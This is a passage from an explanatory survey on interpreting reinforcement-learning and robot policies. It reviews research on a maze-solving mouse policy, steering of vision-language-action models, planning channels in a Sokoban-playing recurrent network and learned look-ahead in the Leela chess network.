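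This network clearly meets the first two premises, since its procedure is one line repeated in each layer and its units are the entries of two small matrices. For the exact weights, the proof covers every possible input, which no set of test runs could do. The weights also distinguish the procedure from the residual gradient method, a similar way of estimating values. That method would need two more nonzero blocks in the second row of Q, and training left those near zero.

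Temporal-difference learning did not appear when every training task had the same state descriptions or the same probabilities of moving between states. It did appear in further experiments with ordinary softmax attention and with tasks based on balancing a pole on a cart. Theory only partly explains why training finds this algorithm. For a single layer, Wang and colleagues proved that once the weights are in a certain family that contains the solution, average training updates keep them there, but they did not prove that training reaches the solution.

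The network also avoids the hardest part of the problem because it only estimates values for a policy fixed by someone else. It doesn't choose actions, so its estimates don't affect which states it receives next.

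## Policies in which variables were found but not the algorithm

Researchers can find a quantity that a policy represents, and change the policy's behaviour by editing that quantity, without knowing how the policy uses it to choose an action. Suppose one neuron in a heating controller represents the room temperature, and raising its activation turns the heating off. The controller clearly uses the temperature, but it could be comparing the current temperature with a fixed target, or predicting the temperature in ten minutes and comparing that with the target. Raising the activation would turn the heating off in either case. Researchers have about this much evidence for most of the policies they have examined. The cases differ in what researchers located, which interventions worked and which steps remain unexplained.

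Early work concentrated on how policies process visual input. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied this in a network that plays the platform game CoinRun. There were still very few other studies of reinforcement learning networks in 2023, when *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues) looked for a policy's goals in its activations.

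### A maze policy that tracks the cheese

The policy controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. It receives the maze as a 64 × 64 pixel image and, at each step, moves the mouse in one of four directions or keeps it still. Langosco and colleagues trained the policy by rewarding it for reaching the cheese, which they always placed somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. This left the policy's goal ambiguous in the same way as in CoinRun.

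Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and looked at 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in many of the others it went towards the corner. Three measurements predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. They were the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. The effect of the straight-line distance is surprising, because a mouse that planned its route should be affected only by the number of steps. It is a weak clue, though, because leaving it out lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in four of 13 similar networks it had no effect or the opposite one.

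The output of a convolutional layer consists of channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the picture. A layer about halfway through this network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in total. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels in mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 that are active where the cheese is.

They tested these channels with activation patching. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's preferred move where the routes split in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the activations came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else. The contrast was weaker across all the squares of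 30 mazes, where move probabilities changed by an average of 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it elsewhere.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching that activation's position. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, chose a target square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead straight to it. In 13 × 13 mazes this averaged 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. At those averages, the mouse would have a 1.3% or 2.6% chance of following a ten-step path exactly, although it might still arrive by a less direct route. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Targets far from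 the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

Other edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding that difference did nothing. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner strengthened the corner's pull on the mouse, but subtracting it did not weaken that pull. A policy that simply weighed the two goals against each other should respond in both directions, so a readout would have to account for the asymmetry.

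Even a perfect record of the cheese's position doesn't tell the mouse which way to turn, because the right path may begin by leading away from the cheese. Somewhere in the second half of the network, the policy combines the position with the layout of the walls, and settles the choice between cheese and corner. Mini and colleagues did not trace either step. The policy might search outwards from the cheese through the open squares, or it might have learned many separate rules about which turn to take at common kinds of junction. Their experiments fit both. (For a network that plays Sokoban, researchers have traced much of the corresponding step.)

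### Different internals behind equal performance

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, studied a simpler mouse without looking for variables. The mouse moves on an open 11 × 11 grid. In 40% of the training episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. Training typically has three phases. The mouse first moves up or left at random, regardless of what it observes. It then heads for the corner and picks up the cheese if it can on the way. Finally, it learns to go straight to the cheese from anywhere.

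A susceptibility relates one part of the network to one starting position. It estimates how the effective complexity of that part would change if training episodes began from that position slightly more often. A part counts as simpler when its weights can vary more without raising the regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the policy earns. For a part C and a starting position s, the susceptibility is, up to details of the sampling,

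χ<sub>C</sub>(s) = −Cov(ΔG<sub>C</sub>, G<sub>s</sub> − G)

where G is the regret over the usual starting positions, G<sub>s</sub> is the regret when every episode starts from s, and ΔG<sub>C</sub> is the rise in G when only the weights in C vary. The covariance is taken over many small random changes to the trained weights. A positive value means that making s more common would make C more complex.

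When the mouse has just learned to reach the cheese from anywhere, the starting positions form two clusters. The first contains positions below the cheese, to its right, or both, where the mouse could already succeed by heading for the corner. The mouse now does equally well from both clusters, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the division. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network still uses a simple routine for the first cluster and a more complex one for the second.

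The measure did identify training examples that matter. Even in the first phase, when the mouse ignores what it sees, a few starting positions stood out, all with the cheese next to the top-left corner and the mouse against the top or left wall. When Elliott and colleagues left these positions out of training, the share of runs that reached the third phase fell from 91% to 67%. Leaving out the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner made almost no difference.

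The evidence for two routines is less convincing. In 80 of 101 networks trained with the cheese placed evenly across the grid, one or two compass directions stood out early in training. Elliott and colleagues pushed the activations towards those for cheese on the opposite side of the mouse, until the mouse no longer preferred a move towards the real cheese. In 76% of the networks they could test, the directions that stood out needed a harder push. By the end of training, the same criterion found such directions in only two of 97 networks, yet the difference in the push needed remained. In another set of runs, this difference was larger in networks that had skipped the corner-seeking phase than in those that had gone through it, the opposite of what we would expect if a routine were inherited from that phase. Elliott and colleagues accept that the clusters may be a passing effect of the change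 from one phase to the next. Their method can show that a network treats some situations differently, but it has not identified any of the steps by which the network gets from the picture to a move.

### A memory circuit in DreamerV3

These mice need no memory, because they see the whole maze at every step. DreamerV3, a recurrent agent that learns a model of its environment, can remember what it saw earlier. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025) describes a search for the small part of the agent that stores memories and acts on them. The search is differentiable, so it can use gradients, as ordinary training does, to choose which parameters to keep. The smallest circuits kept 0.16% of the parameters and performed the task as well as the full agent. Edits guided by the circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

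Finding a circuit doesn't explain what the agent stores, when it replaces an old memory or how a memory leads to an action, though one this small might be easy to read. The full agent may also work differently from the circuit. Deleting everything outside the circuits improved agents that had not finished training, which suggests that choosing what to delete can add ability. Some of a circuit's performance may therefore come from the search that found it.

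### Steering robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations. These policies therefore learn mostly from examples rather than reward, but they act in a closed loop.

Because vision-language-action models are trained on language, researchers can label their neurons with words. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's running total, and researchers can translate that vector into words from the model's vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) collected neurons whose words suggested "fast", "slow", "up" and so on, and held their activations at a fixed value. In simulations with OpenVLA, fixing the "fast"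 neurons made the robot's hand move 28% farther on average than fixing the "slow" ones.

On a real arm, only half of the interventions worked. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements, but the "high" and "fast" neurons changed little. Häon and colleagues also did not run the speed test in a closed loop. At each step they calculated what the steered model would do but let the unsteered model drive the arm, so the test does not show whether the arm would have stayed slow once its slower movements affected what the model saw next.

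Other researchers use features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports features for basic movements, for meanings, and for memorised training episodes. Its steering experiments showed that such features affect what the robot does.

A model has thousands of features, and testing even one takes many complete robot runs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses which features to test. The program picks out key moments from the path of the robot's hand and groups similar moments, such as grasps or releases, across runs of the same task. It then ranks each feature by how closely its activation matches a spike or a step at those moments. Jin and colleagues set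 the top features to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the robot still succeeded in simulation. They used two models, OpenVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub>. The second has one part for images and language and another, the action expert, that generates movements.

| Where the feature was | No change | Changes at key moments | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
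| π<sub>0.5</sub>, image and language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

OpenVLA was the only model in which features that change at key moments mattered more than features that are simply very active. In the action expert, removing either kind stopped the robot from working, which shows that the features are necessary but reveals little about what they do. Removing a feature also harmed other tasks about as much as the task for which Jin and colleagues chose it.

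Amplifying features had gentler effects. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and a different feature added 7.2 cm in a second task. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials. But the first feature came from the random comparison group, so steering the robot with a feature is poor evidence that the ranking had found a variable for height. On a real arm told to approach either red or yellow chips, scaling features changed how close the arm came to the right colour, but Jin and colleagues did not reliably control which colour it approached.

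### Why features may not transfer between tasks

In robot training data, objects tend to appear in the same places, so a feature that seems to represent a bowl may instead represent the bowl's usual place. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tried to separate object from place by recording a model's activations during one task and copying them into the same model during another task in a different scene. With π<sub>0.5</sub>, the robot's actions matched the recorded task better than the current one 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. With two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures were only 52% and 57%.

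Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm with π<sub>0.5</sub>. With copied activations, the arm carried out the recorded task instead of the one in its instruction in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size had this effect in 1 of 48 runs. When they then moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, even if that meant closing its hand on empty air or the wrong block.

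Grant and colleagues conclude that these models hold movement programs tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why moving an object by a few centimetres can make such models fail. The copying experiments are weaker evidence for this than they appear from the numbers. In π<sub>0.5</sub>, the team copied activations into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Activations that late are already close to motor commands, so the arm would probably repeat the recorded movement regardless of how the earlier layers had worked out where to go. Without the copied activations, the same arm went to the object's new position. The late layers seem to hold a destination, but how the model gets that destination from the image has not been worked out.

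Instructions are a clearer example of information that a model holds but doesn't fully use. Linear probes on the late layers distinguished kinds of instruction with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when Grant and colleagues told π<sub>0.5</sub> not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Instructions still affected its behavior. In scenes that allowed several goals, its success rate fell from 93% to 6% when the instruction was blank.

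Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a neuron's vector could shift between models and tasks, so one associated with "up" in one setting might behave differently in another. A feature that has memorised an episode is also of little use in a new task. Swann and colleagues report that adapting a model on a small dataset increases memorisation, while larger datasets encourage general features.

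Methods for finding features don't always transfer from language models to robot models, or from one robot model to another. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues argue that findings from language models are hard to transfer partly because robot models mix different kinds of inputs and outputs and often have hybrid designs. Grant and colleagues ran robot models on activations reconstructed by two kinds of autoencoder, one that processes each planned movement separately and one that averages over all of them. Averaging cut π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success rate from 81% to 3%, but raised X-VLA's from 51% to 80%.

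## A planning algorithm read out of a Sokoban player

Researchers have come closer to reading a whole algorithm out of a policy in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, than in any other game. They have found where a trained network stores its planned route for each box and traced in the weights how it builds those routes. They have not yet explained the corresponding step in the maze-solving mouse.

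### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with a player, some boxes and an equal number of targets. The player moves one square at a time and wins by getting every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so mistakes can be permanent. For example, a box in a corner can never be moved out.

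In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network design whose inner workings later researchers studied. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning on up to 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. The network's input was a picture of the board, and it received rewards mainly for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level.

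DRC(3,3), the version that did best almost everywhere, has three recurrent layers. It runs through them three times before each move, making nine layers of computation in total. Each pass is called a tick. A layer's hidden state has 32 channels, which are grids like those in the maze policy, with one activation per square of the board. The network updates these grids with kernels, 3 × 3 blocks of weights that work the same way at every square. A square's new activation therefore depends mostly on that square and its eight neighbours, although a separate pathway also spreads averages and maxima over the whole board. Ordinary layers of neurons then turn the final grids into a move. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a plan instead of starting again.

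### The behavioural sign of planning

Guez and colleagues defined planning by an agent's behaviour, regardless of its inner workings. They said an agent that plans should handle unfamiliar layouts, learn from fairly little data and perform better when given more time to compute. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while the best of the networks with a built-in planning structure solved 84%. DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of four.

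Researchers tested the effect of extra computation by making the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. This raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose hidden state was not laid out as a grid, did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found the same effect. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues reported in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) that six thinking steps raised the network's solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. The extra steps seem mainly to stop the network from pushing boxes too early. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on the levels that it needed thinking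 steps to solve.

The network had also learned to delay. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the player then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in 60% of levels. Most of the circles therefore seem to serve as thinking time.

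This behaviour does not show what computation produces it. A large set of learned reactions could also benefit from a pause if it took several ticks to settle.

### Plans that probes can read and change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. They trained a DRC(3,3) and fitted probes to its activations. Each probe received one layer's 32 activations at a single square. Some probes predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction the next push would go. Others predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square.

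For box pushes, the probes on the second layer had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 in each of the four directions, where 1 means no missed pushes and no false alarms. Probes that received only the same square of the picture scored between 0 and 0.31. This is a weak baseline because one square shows only what stands on it, but probes that also received the eight surrounding squares still reached only about 0.4.

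Together, the predictions form a map of arrows that usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. The network does not seem to store its plan as a sequence of moves, such as "left, left, up", because probes predicting the player's move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better with the network's activations than with the picture.

The maps take shape over several ticks. Arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often along several routes at once. When Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps, its maps predicted the player's later moves more accurately as the 15 ticks passed. They also built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target earns an immediate reward but cuts the player off from another box and target at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the network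 needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when it was 14. This fits the idea that arrows must travel the length of the corridor before they can affect the first push.

In another set of examples, a wall appeared across a planned route, and the network formed a new route around it. When a wall vanished and opened a shortcut, the network sometimes kept to the old route.

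Since a probe can find information that a network never uses, Bush and colleagues also edited the maps. They prepared 200 levels with a short and a long way for the player to walk, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. Without interference, the network chose the short way. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the right direction to the first square of the long one. For comparison, they added vectors from random probes. The ranges below cover the three layers:

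| Levels | Long route taken, trained probes | Long route taken, random probes |
|---|---|---|
| Two routes for the player | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Two routes for a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edit also changed the rest of the map, so that it traced the whole long route. This suggests that the network builds its plan around the edited squares.

AI agents can now recover much of this evidence. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of language-model agents a trained network and the question Bush and colleagues asked about it, but no findings or internet access. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of the original paper's 11 findings, or 75.8%. Two other agent systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. The original paper may have been in the language models' training data, but the other systems used the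 same models and did badly, so memorization alone probably doesn't explain the result. The agents were best at probing and weaker on interventions and on how plans form, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

### How the network builds a route

Planning from both ends is visible in the weights. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many of them can be read without a probe. In such a channel, a strong activation at a square means that a box on that square will go in the channel's direction, for example right. (In some channels the sign is reversed or the grid is shifted by a square or two, which the analysis corrects.) They sorted the channels into these groups:

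| What the channels hold | Number |
|---|---|
| Routes of boxes | 20 |
| Routes of the player | 10 |
| Routes in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This division lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions, because it can store the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over.

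The weights that process the picture start a route by activating a few squares ahead of each box and a few squares leading up to each target.

Kernels then extend these fragments one square at a time. If "right" is active at a square, a push from there moves the box one square to the right, so a forward kernel activates "right" at that next square as well. A backward kernel extends fragments in the opposite direction, away from the targets. Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the extension kernels as part of a transition model, which represents how each action changes the state of the game, because they encode where a push would leave a box. The network learned this rule without being given it.

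On their own, the kernels would extend routes through walls and past targets. The picture and the channels that mark targets prevent this by contributing negative values at those squares.

These negative values also prune routes. The kernels that spread activation along a route also spread negative values, so a route that runs into a wall weakens from the wall backwards. Once it is weak enough, an alternative can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this a form of backtracking.

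Routes also compete at each square. The short-term channels for different directions weaken one another while each strengthens itself, so a small lead grows until one direction remains. Long-term channels do not compete this way, which protects plans for later moves.

Other channels compute the player's moves by copying each planned push to the square behind the box, where the player has to stand, and extending a walking route to that square. Four channels pick out the direction planned for the player's square, and four more spread it over the whole board, where the final layers can use it. After each move, the new picture cancels the part of the plan the player has just carried out.

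### The procedure on nine squares

Suppose there is a box at A, a target at I, and walls at C and E, with floor around the outside for the player to walk on:

```
A box      B floor    C wall
D floor    E wall     F floor
G floor    H floor    I target
```

The box might go around the central wall by way of B, C and F, or by way of D, G and H. The wall at C blocks the first way. In an idealised version with one channel per direction, which ignores routes outside the nine squares, the procedure runs as follows:

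| Stage | Effect |
|---|---|
| Start | "Right" and "down" become active at A, "right" at H and "down" at F |
| Extension | "Right" spreads from A to B, "down" spreads from A to D, and "right" spreads back from H to G |
| Joining | "Down" at D leads to G, where "right" is already active, so the turning kernels strengthen both |
| Stopping | The wall puts negative values at C |
| Pruning | The negative values weaken "right" at B and then at A, and also "down" at F |
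| Competition | "Down" is now stronger than "right" at A and suppresses it |

The remaining arrows, "down" at A and D and "right" at G and H, take the box to the target in four pushes. In the real network, these stages overlap because all the kernels act on every tick.

If C were floor, both routes would connect at about the same time, and the competition alone would determine which one remained. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level like this, where a box could go down and then right or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one took over within two steps. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

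### Tests of the readout

To check that the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased a channel's memory by setting its previous activations to zero, then let the network recompute them from the picture and the remaining channels.

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

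Erasing path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels. The network therefore keeps most of its plan in the path channels, as the readout indicated, though this test cannot confirm the label of any single channel.

A second test changed the activations of particular channels to make the player take a different move, over a set of 10,000 moves:

| Target of the change | Using channels | Using probes |
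|---|---|---|
| Routes of boxes | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Routes of the player | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The two figures for boxes have margins of error of 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points, so the channels are hardly better than the probes for boxes, though they are much simpler because reading a channel requires no training. The scores are also generous, because a change counts as a success if it can move the box in any of the alternative directions. The probes' average success rate was only 49.3%, according to the 2024 paper. This was partly because the network tended not to make pushes that would have trapped a box.

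Taufeeque and colleagues tested pruning by making the negative values at walls positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in places where part of a route was about to fade next to a negative value. The change prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure is not surprising, since competition also produces negative values in short-term channels, but the evidence for pruning is weaker there.

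The most demanding test was to use the readout to repair a failure. The network could solve one winding level on a 20 × 20 board but not on a 40 × 40 board, where the activations faded after 10 to 15 squares. (To run the network on large boards, the researchers had to replace its final layers with a small probe.) If the fading caused the failure, stronger kernels should fix it. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by a constant, and the network solved the 40 × 40 level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 as the value that worked and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.

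Success on a board 16 times the area of the training boards is good evidence that routes grow by repeated extension. It is weaker evidence that the path channels alone are responsible, because strengthening only their kernels was less effective.

The main patterns also appeared in four more networks that started from different random weights. A program that labelled channels by how well they predicted future moves found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each network. All four had forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed the competition pattern. In the original network, this pattern had formed after 19 million of the two billion training steps.

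### What the readout leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial. They could not interpret 21 channels, which they think are not very useful. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the extracted algorithm does not explain what triggers the switch. Moving the player or part of an obstacle by one square can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason.

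The weights are messier than the description. The neat extension kernels are averages over many kernels, and most of the individual kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues display do not match the ideal pattern, though many differ only by a shift or an extra square or two. They also did not replace the network with a program that follows the procedure, so it is unclear how many of the network's moves the description would reproduce.

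The network's layout also made this analysis unusually easy. Each channel is a grid that matches the board, so a researcher can see a route in it directly, and a one-square push corresponds to a one-square shift in a kernel. A network without this layout might plan in the same way but spread the route over combinations of neurons that nobody recognises. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a convolutional network without recurrence and in a DRC that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. However, their evidence comes mainly from probes and interventions, and does not show that these networks build their plans in the same way as the Sokoban player.

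### Whether the network searches

In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They could not find a representation of each plan's value. The thinking time a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

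The 2025 paper gives more support for using the word. It lists four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function for choosing among the results. Taufeeque and colleagues match each of these to something in the network. They identify the value function with the strength of activation in the path channels, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the route with the stronger activation.

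The match is weakest for value. Each step reduces the reward, so a route's value should fall with its length, but the activations do not reflect this. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of seven. When they set the starting hidden state so that both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary play, the network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect first, not because it compares their lengths.

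Whether path activations are really values matters for the same paper's larger claim that this network is a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The network has something like a goal, since it connects boxes to targets even on unfamiliar boards. But if the activations are not really values, it might be better to say that the network has learned a good path-finding procedure than that it weighs outcomes.

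The network can fairly be said to search in the loose sense that a path-finding program searches a map, because it explores several routes and abandons those that fail. It also meets most of the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use. The doubtful part is evaluation, because the network seems to detect obstacles and conflicts rather than score complete plans. Even this detection is only partly explained, because in some of their examples the network drops a route when no wall blocks the box but the player could not get behind it to push. Pruning that starts from walls does not obviously account for those cases.

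## Look-ahead in chess networks and when it fails to decide the move

An algorithm inside a network can affect the network's output without determining it. The clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a chess engine whose network represents moves several turns ahead. In thousands of positions, the right move ranks first partway through the network, but another move ranks first by the end.

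### Leela's network and its search

Leela combines a trained network with a search program that people wrote. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in the position, and c is a number that changes slowly. The search therefore favours moves that have turned out well and, among moves it has hardly tried, those the network rates highly. At the end, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

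The search also supplies the training data. Leela plays games against itself, and training adjusts the network until its move probabilities match the share of the search's tries each move received. The network learns to guess in one pass what a search of hundreds of positions would conclude. It could do this by looking ahead internally or by applying many rules about what good moves look like.

Researchers study the network without the search, because the search's own look-ahead would hide any that the network does. The network plays well even without search. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network and no search reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Newer Leela networks are stronger still, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports that engines built on them won tournaments against fields that included Stockfish,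 generally considered the strongest engine.

The most studied version is a 15-layer transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final vectors at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. This layout gives researchers an obvious place to look for future moves.

### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the solver's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

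They dropped every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves more than a 10% chance, since simple rules might solve it. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela gave any of these moves less than a 50% chance. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

For each puzzle, the researchers changed one piece so that Leela no longer chose the winning move but the small network's output hardly changed. They then patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. In the example, the network's choice of a knight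 move depends on what it stores at h4, a square the rook will reach only two moves later.

One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, helps carry that information to the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the one attention value, out of about 1.5 million in the network, that links the two squares, and the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads attend between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. The researchers took the heads that match the piece making the third move and blocked them from reading the square where it lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move.

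A probe given the square where the first move lands predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues make only limited claims from this evidence. They do not describe the algorithm, and they tested for one line of play, not whether the network compares several. Their positions are also unusual, since they kept only about 2.5% of the original puzzles. In 83% of these, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

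*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still predict the seventh move, but with low accuracy. The mechanism also varied with the type of puzzle. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the square of the first move, particularly if checkmate followed. No single head stood out when the first three moves were to three different squares.

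Cruz also tested 609 positions in which Leela was split about evenly between two first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that the network compares the two continuations, although Cruz accepts that the tests cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In some positions, L12H12 carried information about the best line even though Leela chose a different move.

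### Right answers that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied such positions systematically. They used the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a network into the output they would produce if the later layers added nothing. Leela rescales its activations after every step, so the researchers set the later layers' contributions to zero but kept the rescaling.

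The moves they read out in this way are meaningful. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different depths, the chess rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the whole network. But the lens can miss information that a layer holds in a different form. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested this in a language model that reasons about chess. At one layer, the plain logit lens recovered the next piece to be mentioned about 0% of the time, while a lens that first translates the activations recovered it 94% of the time.

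Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and also required Leela to find the rest of the solution once given the first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved.

In one of them, Black can sacrifice the queen and checkmate with a rook on the next turn. After the second-to-last layer, the queen move has a probability of 57% and a quiet pawn move has 9%. In the final output, the pawn move is ahead by 36.1% to 36.0%. The last layer multiplies the odds of the pawn move relative to the queen move by about 6.5. Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances is 8% before the sacrifice and 99% after it.

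Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice, 77% begin with a check and 78% begin with a capture. In 68% of them, Leela plays a quiet move instead of the overridden one.

The total of 8,648 probably overstates how often look-ahead finds the answer, because a puzzle counts if any earlier layer ranks the right move first. Early layers tend to favour captures, so they sometimes rank a winning capture first without looking ahead. A stricter count includes only the 3,781 puzzles in which the right move still ranks first after the second-to-last layer.

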